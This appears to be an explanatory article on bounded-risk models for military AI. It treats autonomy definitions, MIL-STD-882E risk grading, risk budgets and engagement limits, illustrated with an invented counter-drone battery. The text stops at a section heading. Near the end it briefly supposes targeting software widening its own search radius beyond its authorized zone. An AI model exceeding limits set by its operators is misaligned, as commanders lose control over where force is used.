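# Bounded-risk models for military AI: limiting the harm when a system fails

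## What a bounded-risk model is

A bounded-risk model for a military AI system is a set of stated limits on what the system may do, how likely a serious failure may be, and how much harm one failure can cause. It includes the means of enforcing and checking those limits. Its designers assume that the AI will sometimes be wrong, so they try to make errors rare and also decide in advance how much harm an error may cause.

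In an invented example, an air base has a counter-drone battery with 24 interceptors, small missiles that destroy drones in flight. Once the crew switches the battery to automatic, its software classifies whatever the radar detects and can fire without human approval. Twenty crewed aircraft pass through the battery's area each day. The failure the base wants to limit is the battery firing at one of them.

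Such mistakes also happen without automation. On March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived. Investigators had not yet reported their findings when Air & Space Forces Magazine published *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, but people familiar with the matter believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter, was responsible. Returning the battery's firing decision to a person would change the risk to the 20 aircraft but not remove it.

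### Who selects the target

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and many writers borrow the American one. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further human action. Whether a weapon qualifies depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is.

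Some weapons therefore qualify without containing any AI. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Schraagen gives the example of the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, naval guns from the 1970s that defend a ship against incoming missiles. Once the crew switches the gun on, it searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within ranges that operators have set. Like the invented battery, it would also fire at a friendly aircraft that matched the profile.

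Much of the debate instead describes systems by where a person sits in a decision "loop". Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes three cases. With a human in the loop, the machine stops after each step and waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the machine goes on to the next step while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can see a failure and correct it in time.

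The two vocabularies match only loosely. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Yet that category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no further approval after launch. "On the loop" corresponds to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense treats as a type of autonomous weapon. These definitions come from the Pentagon's January 2023 directive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

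The same hardware can also move between categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which the American company Anduril markets as having an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve or abort each attack. The invented battery has the same choice of modes. A crew member is in the loop when approving every shot, and on the loop when only watching a screen with a stop button. A limit on the battery means little unless it specifies the mode it applies to.

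A decision-support system recommends targets or plans to people but does not itself use force, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should cover it anyway, because advice can shape a lethal decision. *If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a British training card from the Centre for Military Ethics, warns that one strategic decision based on a false recommendation could do far more ethical damage than any single action by an autonomous weapon.

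### A phrase without a settled meaning

"Bounded risk model" is not an established term in weapons safety. *3 Guardrails Every AI Solution Needs to Achieve Mission Readiness*, a web page from the software vendor Virtualitics, uses it to mean a set of fixed, non-negotiable limits on what an AI can do. This definition is incomplete because a commander also needs to know how often those limits will fail and what happens when they do.

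*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have been replacing traditional safety methods and vocabulary with ill-defined alternatives, and that this lowers the safety thresholds for military AI. "Bounded risk" could easily become another such alternative unless it is tied to quantities that safety engineers already use. Scharre defines the risk of an autonomous system as both the probability and the consequences of a loss of control. The Department of Defense uses the same two quantities in its policy, which is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The definition gives no number for "acceptable",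 so a bounded-risk model has to supply one.

The closest concept in the research literature is "bounded autonomy", which Schraagen models on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon held that people reason sensibly only within a simplified picture of the world, because the real one exceeds their mental capacity. By analogy, a weapon acts autonomously only within a simplified model of its surroundings. Schraagen separates "mission autonomy", meaning what the system should do and under which constraints, from "platform autonomy", meaning its freedom to select and engage targets within those constraints. Humans, often hundreds of them, decide the mission part through design, testing and the planning of attacks. This implies that less effort should go into preventing failures after activation and more into enforcing constraints.

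A bounded-risk model includes that advice but requires more. In Schraagen's account every current weapon has bounded autonomy, so the label does not distinguish a tightly limited battery from a carelessly limited one. The philosopher Linda Eggert also objects that control before activation hardly shows that control afterward is unnecessary. Schraagen accepts this, but answers that if a weapon departs from what its programmers intended, testing should have revealed the fault. Tests can miss faults, so the base in the invented example also needs a limit on its battery that still works when they do.

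### Action, probability and consequence

An action limit is a rule about where, when and against what the system may fire. The battery's rules might permit fire only within a marked zone around the base, only during a declared drone attack, and only at objects the software has classified as drones. The Department of Defense requires something similar of real weapons, which must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else end it or get further input from the operator.

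Action limits differ in how much they depend on the AI being right. If the software mistakes a helicopter for a drone, the rule about drones won't stop the battery from shooting it down. The rule about the zone still holds, because a separate and much simpler component (a run-time monitor) can compare the target's position with a map and block the shot if the target is outside the zone. The monitor won't block a shot at a helicopter inside the zone.

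A probability limit is the highest tolerated chance of a stated harm over a stated period or number of uses:

P(harm exceeds L) ≤ δ

Here L is a level of harm and δ (delta) is the highest chance of exceeding it that the authorities will tolerate. If the harm is the number of crewed aircraft the battery fires at in a year, and L is zero, then the chance of it firing at even one that year must be no more than δ. The period has to be stated because a chance that looks negligible for one pass may not be negligible over a year, when twenty aircraft a day make 7,300 passes. Choosing L and δ is a separate task, which starts from the worst failure that could realistically occur.

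A consequence limit caps the harm that one failure can cause, however wrong the AI is. It builds on what Scharre calls damage potential, the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings and how long the correction takes. For example, a self-driving car is less dangerous on a closed track than on a crowded street. In the extreme case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

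For the invented battery, that would mean 24 interceptors, more than the crewed aircraft that pass in a day, so the size of the magazine offers no protection. The base could take two measures that don't require anyone to know why the software failed. It could add a mechanical lock that stops the launcher after a few shots until a person resets it. It could also keep crewed aircraft out of the area whenever the battery is on automatic, which changes the battery's surroundings rather than its software.

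A human supervisor can also serve as a consequence limit. The Department of Defense defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Their ability to do so depends on the intervention window, the time in which a person can still stop or change an action. If an interceptor hits an aircraft before the supervisor understands what is happening, supervision has not limited that harm.

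### Why an average does not limit the worst case

It may seem simpler to set one figure for the average harm per mission. Two invented systems show what goes wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fails | 1 mission in 100 | 1 mission in 10,000 |
| Casualties in each failure | 1 | 100 |
| Average casualties per mission | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of more than 10 casualties in a mission | 0 | 0.0001 |

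Both systems meet a ceiling of 0.01 casualties per mission, but a probability limit can distinguish them. With L at 10 casualties and δ at 1 in 100,000, A passes and B fails. B's risk is also harder to detect from experience. If missions are independent, a force could fly 1,000 of them with system B and have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no casualties, while the same number with system A would produce about ten.

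Average harm gives some information about the risk of disaster. By Markov's inequality, the probability of harm of at least a given size is no greater than the average divided by that size. With an average of 0.01 casualties per mission, at most 1 mission in 10,000 can cause 100 or more casualties, which is exactly system B's rate. But the inequality does not limit how large a disaster can be. A system that kills 10,000 people in one mission out of a million has the same average.

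A limit on the probability of exceeding L casualties does not account for how far a failure exceeds L. If system B's rare failure killed 1,000 people instead of 100, the chance of exceeding 10 casualties would still be 1 in 10,000. The choice of L also matters. With L at zero, B looks a hundred times safer than A because it fails a hundred times less often. A probability limit therefore needs a consequence limit beside it. At the invented base, the yearly average could be the same for a battery that occasionally fires one mistaken shot and a battery that works perfectly for years and then fires at every aircraft in range in a single afternoon.

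### Speed and an adversary

Civilian engineers also set limits on rare, severe failures. Two features of war make the job harder.

One is speed. A decision cycle is the sequence of detecting something, working out what it is, deciding what to do and acting. Each side tries to finish its cycle before the other does, and automatic fire shortens the cycle by removing the wait for a person. This also shrinks the intervention window. Scharre points out that even a supervisor who can intervene in principle will do so late, because communications lag or because it takes time to realize that the system has gone wrong.

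Stopping is not reliably safe, either. Many civilian machines can shut down when in doubt, but a battery that holds its fire may let an armed drone reach the base. The Department of Defense therefore states that minimizing failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Officials who review counter-drone requests are also under pressure to act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them, in a memorandum dated September 28, 2026, to treat any delay as an operational risk. The order covers safety reviews as well as radio-frequency approvals. It also puts a single task force in charge of keeping shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures for those reviews, which could save each base from starting afresh. But a reviewer who has to answer for every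 week of delay will find it harder to ask for another test of how the battery treats helicopters.

The other feature is an enemy. In a contested environment, an opponent jams, deceives or attacks the system and its communications. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and spoofing (sending false signals) among the causes of failure. Bad weather can also defeat a sensor, but an enemy can deliberately exploit the sensor's weak point. Suppose the enemy discovers that a drone flying close behind a transport plane draws the battery's fire onto the plane, and starts using this as a tactic. Testers had recorded it as a rare coincidence, so the δ they measured no longer describes the battery's situation.

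Jamming can also cut a system off from its human supervisor. The Congressional Research Service notes that militaries want autonomy partly for places where communications fail. In those places, a distant supervisor cannot stop the system. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025. It can reportedly find, select and strike a target where radio control is impossible.

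Modern AI is also brittle, meaning that its performance drops steeply when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Operators may not notice such errors, since it is hard to inspect how the model produces its outputs. War makes unfamiliar conditions likely. Schraagen quotes a fellow contributor, Lindsay, as saying that AI depends on plentiful data and stable judgments, and that war destroys both.

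The old naval guns avoided much of this because navies used them for one narrow job. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation urging Congress to legislate, warns that militaries are now putting modern AI into many more settings than those "earlier, more bounded autonomous systems" faced. Even moving the invented battery to a base with different air traffic would put it in a new setting, and testers would have to establish its δ again there.

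## Setting the limit: the worst credible failure and how likely it may be

The US military's procedure for grading dangerous failures can help a program choose L and δ. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the steps from listing hazards to deciding which risks to accept. In its directive on autonomous weapons, the department tells designers to follow this standard.

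Version E of MIL-STD-882 is still current, with one amendment. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes of September 2023, which added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programs to identify requirements for reducing it. The list includes no change to the grades of severity or probability. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a technical group found 62 gaps in the standard, but a version F first needs a recommendation and an approval. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited version E in a supplement issued on May 1, 2026.

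### From a list of hazards to the worst credible failure

A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident. Engineers look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the way people operate the system and the place where they use it, and they check the accident records of similar systems. For the invented battery, the hazards might include software that mistakes a helicopter for a drone, a radar that confuses the tracks of a drone and a transport plane, an outdated map of the firing zone, and debris that falls on the barracks after a successful interception.

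The team then works out how bad each hazard could get. The worst credible failure is the most harmful outcome that could realistically occur. The battery has 24 interceptors, but it could not realistically destroy 24 aircraft in a day, because only 20 pass and few are in range at once. A faulty software update could realistically make every helicopter look like a drone, however, and the battery would repeat the mistake until somebody stopped it. The worst credible failure is therefore an attack on every crewed aircraft that comes into range before the battery's crew intervenes, rather than a single stray shot.

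In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues borrow a checklist from climate research that helps with this step. It covers the hazard, the people and things within its reach (exposure), how easily they could be harmed (vulnerability) and the measures that could reduce the harm (response). A bigger warhead increases the hazard, and a new helicopter route over the base increases exposure even if the battery stays the same.

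Designers can also treat a failure as incredible only because they have not thought of it. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, recounts a 1964 accident in which a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons caught fire on an icy runway. The weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang argues that the accident showed the need to build safety into the design systematically, instead of preparing a weapon for a list of expected environments.

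### Grading the failure

The Department of Defense uses four grades of severity. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. Shooting down one crewed aircraft and shooting down ten are both graded catastrophic, so the base has to state its own L.

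Engineers combine the severity with a probability level to get a risk level. For a failure that could kill someone, the standard gives these results:

| Probability level | Example figures | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |

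A potentially fatal hazard never reaches "low", however improbable, unless the designers eliminate it. The probability figures are examples, and a program may count them per flight hour, per missile firing, per year or over the life of an item. A committee chose the numbers, according to slides on the standard's previous version by the NDIA, an American defense-industry association. The committee had too few levels to move by a factor of ten each time, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a figure from munitions work, where it seemed "unapproachable". Because of that skip, "remote" covers a thousandfold range, which is too wide to serve as δ.

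No risk level in the matrix is prohibited either. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so even a "high" risk is allowed if that authority accepts it.

Before anyone signs off on the risk, engineers should try to reduce it. The department ranks the ways of doing so, from best to worst, as designing the hazard out, changing the design to make the accident rarer or milder, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. A mechanical lock on the battery's launcher, which is a safety device, therefore ranks above an order that keeps crewed aircraft away while the battery is on automatic, which is a procedure. The department advises against relying on procedures alone when a failure could kill.

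### Grading software by its control

Software needs a further step, because the department considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. Past data on other programs do not help much, since most software is specific to its application. Engineers therefore also grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware:

- **Level 1, autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time.
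- **Level 2, semi-autonomous:** an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays.
- **Level 3, redundant fault tolerant:** a person or another controller must complete the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
- **Level 4, influential:** the software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
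- **Level 5, no safety impact.**

These labels do not match those in the autonomous-weapons directive, where "semi-autonomous" means that an operator has selected the target. The hypothetical battery starts at level 1 when it is in automatic mode. A run-time monitor with enough time to block a shot could move it to level 2, but only for errors the monitor can detect. Requiring a crew member to approve every shot moves it to level 3 only if independent safeguards back that person up.

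The level and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do. For a potentially fatal failure, levels 1 and 2 require analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Level 3 requires the same work except for the code analysis. A program that skips any of the required work at levels 1 or 2 must record the software's contribution to the risk as "high".

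Another set of NDIA slides quotes a rule from the joint software-safety handbook. In a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes, engineers must give a software error a probability of 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. For the battery, engineers would assume that the software will misidentify an aircraft and ask what else would prevent the shot. The rule suits AI well because reading a neural network's code reveals little about behavior it learned from data. The Department of Defense calls further development of system-safety engineering for AI and autonomy "imperative".

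### Numbers that militaries have used

The strictest precedent concerns accidental nuclear explosions. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, set two limits that Wolfgang quotes. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or 1 in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash. Both limits cover detonations with a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT that occur before the warhead receives the signal that prepares it for arming. In Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek gives the same two figures for today's weapons.

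Walske was reacting to two bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both scattered radioactive material, and at Palomares the cleanup removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. But neither produced a nuclear yield, so neither was covered by the limits.

Wolfgang gives no calculation behind the two figures, though officials had looked for one earlier. The Federation of American Scientists published an account of a 1957 report on acceptable probabilities of premature detonation from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The Sandia report drew on a 1955 Army study that tried to relate accidental nuclear explosions to the rate and size of disasters the country had already suffered.

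Test ranges have to protect people nearby from missiles that go astray. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) advises American ranges to contain every hazard if they can, but a commander may tolerate a limited risk if they can't. The council treats the public, who have not agreed to the risk, separately from staff essential to the mission, who have. It has a separate standard for drones, with its own criteria for expected casualties.

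*Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis*, by Keese and Barton, reports that Sandia has long limited the probability of a casualty among non-participants in hazardous tests to 1 in a million. The US rule for civil rocket launches, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, instead limits the expected number of public casualties to 0.0001 per flight, excluding people in aircraft. Because this is an average, a launch with a small chance of disaster could still meet the limit. The Range Commanders Council has separate criteria for catastrophes, and in 2023 it stopped calling them provisional.

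One reason to tolerate some risk in weapons tests is a lack of space. Feller and Maharik note in *Risk Criteria for High-Performance Weapons* that the American range at White Sands had 6,107 square miles for tests, while all of Israel before 1967 covered 8,031. A small country cannot always keep every possible impact inside an empty area, so it must sometimes either accept some risk or give up the test.

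Strike planners have used another kind of number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a planned strike is expected to cause more civilian casualties than this value, the commander must refer it to a higher authority. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for a strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The figure was a policy choice about who decides, and it counts the expected side effects of attacking an intended target. The base cannot use it as a limit on mistaken attacks, because a cut-off of 30 does not mean that 30 deaths from a software error are tolerable.

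### Dividing the risk into a budget

Suppose the authorities allow the hypothetical battery at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing at any crewed aircraft, so L is zero and δ is 1 in 10,000. The testers need to convert this daily limit into a limit for each of the 20 aircraft.

Boole's inequality provides the conversion. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

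P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

If p is the chance of a wrongful firing during one pass, the daily chance cannot exceed 20p. Setting 20p equal to 1 in 10,000 gives p = 0.000005, or 5 wrongful firings per million passes. Proving by testing that a system meets such a low limit is a separate problem.

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the exact answer is 5.0002 per million, so the simpler method loses almost no accuracy. If one fault tends to affect every aircraft on the same day, the sum overstates the chance of a bad day. The estimate is then cautious, but a bad day would involve many aircraft.

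The risk rating depends on the period over which the probability is measured. A chance of one in 10,000 per day falls under "remote" in the Pentagon's table, which makes the risk "serious". Over a year, the same battery has about a 3.6 percent chance of firing at a crewed aircraft, which falls under "probable" and makes the risk "high". If 50 bases each ran an identical battery at its limit and failures were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful firing within a year would be about 84 percent. Whoever sets δ should therefore state whether it covers one battery or the whole force.

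The base can also divide the 5 per million among the stages that lead to a shot. It might allow 1 per million for tracking errors, 3.5 for classification errors and 0.5 for faulty launch commands. Each engineering team then has its own limit, and meeting all the limits keeps the total within 5 per million as long as the list of causes is complete. A cautious base would reserve part of the total for unlisted causes.

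Dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps of a plan is rarely the best choice. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), by Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams, presents a method for chance-constrained planning, in which a vehicle must reach its goal while its total chance of failure stays below a set limit. The algorithm starts with one division of the risk and calculates the best plan for it. It then moves risk from steps that are not using their full share to steps where the safety margin restricts the plan. It repeats the process until the plan stops improving, and the total risk never exceeds the limit.

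The base could do the same with its aircraft. Suppose 4 of the 20 are helicopters, which resemble drones more than transport planes do. The base could allow 15 wrongful firings per million passes for helicopters and 2.5 for the other 16 aircraft. The daily total would still be 1 in 10,000. But this would make a helicopter crew's risk six times that of a transport crew, so the base also needs a limit on the risk to any one person.

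Safeguards in series work differently, because all of them have to fail before the accident happens. Wolfgang describes how nuclear engineers use two devices that each fail at most 1 time in 1,000 instead of one device that fails at most 1 time in a million. The one-in-a-million rate would be almost impossible to verify, since it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts. Similarly, if the battery's classifier wrongly selected an aircraft on 1 pass in 1,000, a monitor would have to stop 199 of every 200 such shots to bring the rate down to 5 per million. But multiplying the two chances is valid only if the failures are independent, an assumption Boole's sum doesn't require.

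### When the size of the failure matters

Unlike a probability limit, conditional value at risk also depends on how severe the worst failures are. It is the average harm in the worst cases, for example in the worst 1 in 10,000 missions. If X is the harm and ε is the share of cases that count as the worst, a standard formula is:

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + E(max(X − t, 0)) / ε ]

Here E is the average and t is a trial threshold. At the best choice of t, the formula gives the average over exactly the worst share ε of outcomes, even when many are tied.

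In the previous section, system A caused 1 casualty on 1 mission in 100 and system B caused 100 on 1 mission in 10,000. Over the worst 1 in 10,000 missions, the average is 1 casualty for A and 100 for B. If B's failure caused 1,000 casualties, its average would rise to 1,000.

The choice of ε matters as much as that of L. Over the worst 1 in 1,000 missions, system B's average harm falls to 10, because nine-tenths of those missions cause no harm. The estimate also depends on the rarest events, which testers know least about.

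Conditional value at risk is a better measure than a probability limit when failures vary greatly in size and nothing physically caps them. It would suit a battery that might fire at one aircraft or at every aircraft in range. If a lock reliably stops the launcher after a few shots, the size of a failure varies much less, and a probability limit is easier to explain and check. A probability limit is also enough when even the smallest event is intolerable, as with a nuclear detonation.

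### The dispute over weakened thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that militaries are fielding AI that would not meet established risk thresholds. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that technical experts should calculate risks and a democratic society should decide which to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now estimate the risk and, in effect, also decide what is tolerable, and justify this by citing a supposed arms race with China. The AI Now Institute, where both work, goes further and sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide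 adequate evidence of safety.

Their evidence shows more clearly that thresholds are missing or vague than that they have been lowered. They criticize company safety frameworks that promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it, and they cite Israel's use of AI to recommend targets in Gaza despite known errors. But they don't compare the measured failure rate of a fielded weapon with an earlier numerical limit. MIL-STD-882E sets no fixed ceiling for such a comparison, since an authorized official may accept any level of risk. Their argument about who should choose the thresholds is stronger. Blanchard and colleagues also want thresholds to be set through deliberation among many parties, though they concede it is hard to say who belongs to the relevant community when the weapons are a global concern.

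The invented limit also has a weakness, because it covers only the base as a whole. Starr separates risk to society from risk to an individual, and the limit does not show how much danger each pilot faces. At 5 wrongful firings per million passes, a pilot who passes the battery once a day has about a 1.8 in 1,000 chance each year of being fired at. If every such shot were fatal, that would be 18 times Starr's upper limit for the public, although military pilots accept more danger than the public does.

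The opposing argument is that delay and inaction also kill. It underlies Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to treat delays in counter-drone reviews as an operational risk. Comparing the two risks requires a few more invented numbers. Suppose a wrongful firing kills 10 people and its probability is at the limit of 1 in 10,000 per day. Automatic fire then causes 0.001 expected deaths a day. Suppose also that drones attack on one day in 100, that automatic fire reduces the chance of one getting through by 5 percentage points, and that a drone that gets through kills 10 people. Automatic fire then prevents 0.005 expected deaths a day, five times as many as it causes. If attacks come on only one day in 1,000, it causes twice as many expected deaths as it prevents. The two are equal at one attack every 500 days.

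The same arithmetic can justify a delay. Suppose a reviewer sees a 10 percent chance that the software has a fault with helicopters, which would raise the chance of a wrongful firing to 1 in 100 per day. This possibility adds 0.01 expected deaths a day, twice what automatic fire saves when attacks come every 100 days. A short test that could find the fault would be worth the wait. Using automatic fire only on days with an attack may be better than either fielding the battery at once or holding it back. If the base has enough warning to do this, it keeps most of the benefit and avoids nearly all of the risk to aircraft.

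A single scale therefore works for comparing ways to use one system at one base, but the total does not show that the people the battery protects are not always the people it endangers. It also does not show how good the evidence is. The attack rate comes from intelligence and the error rate comes from tests, so the two estimates may rest on evidence of very different quality. Blanchard and colleagues recommend judging the background knowledge behind such estimates alongside likelihood and severity.

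Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The comparison is still relevant for the base, since the alternative is a human crew, and human crews also shoot down friendly aircraft. But an equal error rate would not make the two equally safe, because a crew that has shot down one friendly aircraft will probably hesitate before firing again, while faulty software will treat the next aircraft the same way.

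## Writing limits on targets, place, time and number of engagements

Testers can measure the hypothetical battery against a ceiling of 5 wrongful firings per million passes, but that ceiling doesn't determine whether the battery should fire at the object now on its radar. The battery needs yes-or-no rules for that decision. The commander starts with a broad aim, such as protecting the base from drones without endangering friendly aircraft, and the staff turn it into rules a machine can check. Together these rules describe the mission envelope, which is the declared role, conditions and place for which people trust the system.

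The staff might write five rules:

| Rule | What the battery checks | What could make the check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Place: intercept only within 3 kilometers of the base | The predicted point of impact, against a map | A radar error or an outdated map |
| Time: permission lasts 30 minutes | A clock | A wrongly set clock |
| Number: four shots, then a person must renew permission | A counter on the launcher | A restart that returns the counter to zero |
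| Situation: fire only during a declared drone attack | A switch that the duty officer sets | An officer who forgets to end the alert |
| Target: fire only at drones | The classifier's label | The classifier's own mistakes |

The place rule refers to the point of impact because targets move. A drone flying at 40 meters per second covers 400 meters in the ten seconds an interceptor might need to reach it. If the battery checked only where the drone was at launch, it could begin an engagement inside the zone and finish it outside. An interceptor with a ten-second flight must also launch at least ten seconds before permission expires. The staff should define the limit on number by interceptors launched, because a battery that fires two at each target could fire eight under a cap of four engagements.

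They also have to choose a fallback action, which is what the system does when it is about to break a limit or cannot determine whether it would. If the radar loses a target's position, the battery could hold fire and alert the crew. Holding fire preserves the limit, but it may let an armed drone come closer while the radar recovers. An interceptor already in the air needs a different fallback, such as turning toward empty ground, because it is too late to hold fire.

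### What a machine can check

Position, time and the number of shots are measured quantities, so a run-time monitor can check all three without relying on the classifier. The radar, the clock and the counter can fail too, but engineers can test them separately by ordinary methods.

The target rule is weaker because the evidence that an object is a drone comes from the software that the rule is meant to restrain. The staff can replace part of that judgment with measurements, as the designers of the old naval guns did with speed and angle of approach. A ban on firing at anything above a certain size on radar would protect large transport planes even if the classifier labeled them all drones. It would do less to protect a small helicopter flying low and slowly. The staff can also choose the wrong size limit, but a reviewer can read and question that number much more easily than a neural network.

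Even a perfect classifier could not establish whether a drone near the base is a military target, since it might belong to a farmer or a television crew. Under the law of war, an object becomes a lawful target through its nature, location, purpose or use, and only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. No sensor measures purpose, but the staff can make that judgment themselves and have the machine check only that they have made it. The duty officer's switch works this way. The officer, who may be wrong, judges whether an attack is under way, so the battery does not have to.

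### The American wording

The Department of Defense requires testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operators intend. The weapon must also stay within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If it cannot meet these limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

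The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive limited engagements only in time. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 revision added a geographic limit and left room for further constraints, but also softened the requirement. The earlier wording called for measures that would "ensure" compliance. The newer wording is more realistic, because no test program can rule out every failure, but the department gives no figure for how much confidence is enough.

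A machine also cannot check an engagement against a commander's intentions until someone has expressed them as coordinates and time limits. The department leaves that step to each program and unit. It does not explicitly require a cap on the number of engagements, although "other constraints" could include one.

The department distinguishes a type of target from a specific group of targets, which the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select. For example, a model of tank is a type, while a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group. The crew of the invented battery cannot select a specific group before an attack because nobody knows which drones will come. In automatic mode, the crew can specify only a type of target and must rely on the classifier to recognize it.

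The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would make the limits more explicit. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on June 8, 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. It would therefore not cover a naval gun that follows fixed rules without AI, although the Pentagon's directive does.

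| | Pentagon directive (2023) | HALO Act bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | Consistent with the intentions of commander and operators | A designated timeframe and a designated area |
| Targets | No designated set in the engagement rule | A designated set of potential targets |
| Changes to the limits | No explicit ban on a system widening its own limits | None without explicit human authorization |
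| If the system cannot comply | Terminate, or get further input from an operator | Terminate until an operator and a commander have evaluated the problem |

The word "designated" is useful because it means someone has to write the limit down before the weapon is used. Without the ban on a system widening its own limits, software that found no drones within 3 kilometers might search out to 5 kilometers and still appear to serve its commander's aim.

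Some of the U.S. Senate bill's other terms would be hard to turn into machine rules. The bill does not define a "designated set of potential targets", which could mean one formation of aircraft or every drone in the sky. A set can also grow without anyone editing it. If engineers retrain the battery's classifier and the new version labels some helicopters as drones, the battery fires at more kinds of object even though the written rule still lists only drones. A check that compares only the old and new settings would miss the change. The bill would also require a commander's review before a system takes actions "likely to result in unintended engagement", but a battery that has mistaken a helicopter for a drone has no basis for flagging the shot as a likely error.

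The bill's stopping rule could be too slow for air defense, because people would have to assess what went wrong and recommend changes before restarting the system. That makes sense after the system fires at a friendly aircraft. But if reaching a four-shot cap during a real attack also counted as a failure to complete the engagement, the base could be undefended during the assessment. The rules should distinguish a planned pause from a fault.

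The wording of the Pentagon's directive may change often. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered annual reviews of the directive after its initial update. A program that cites the directive in its own rules should therefore specify the version.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

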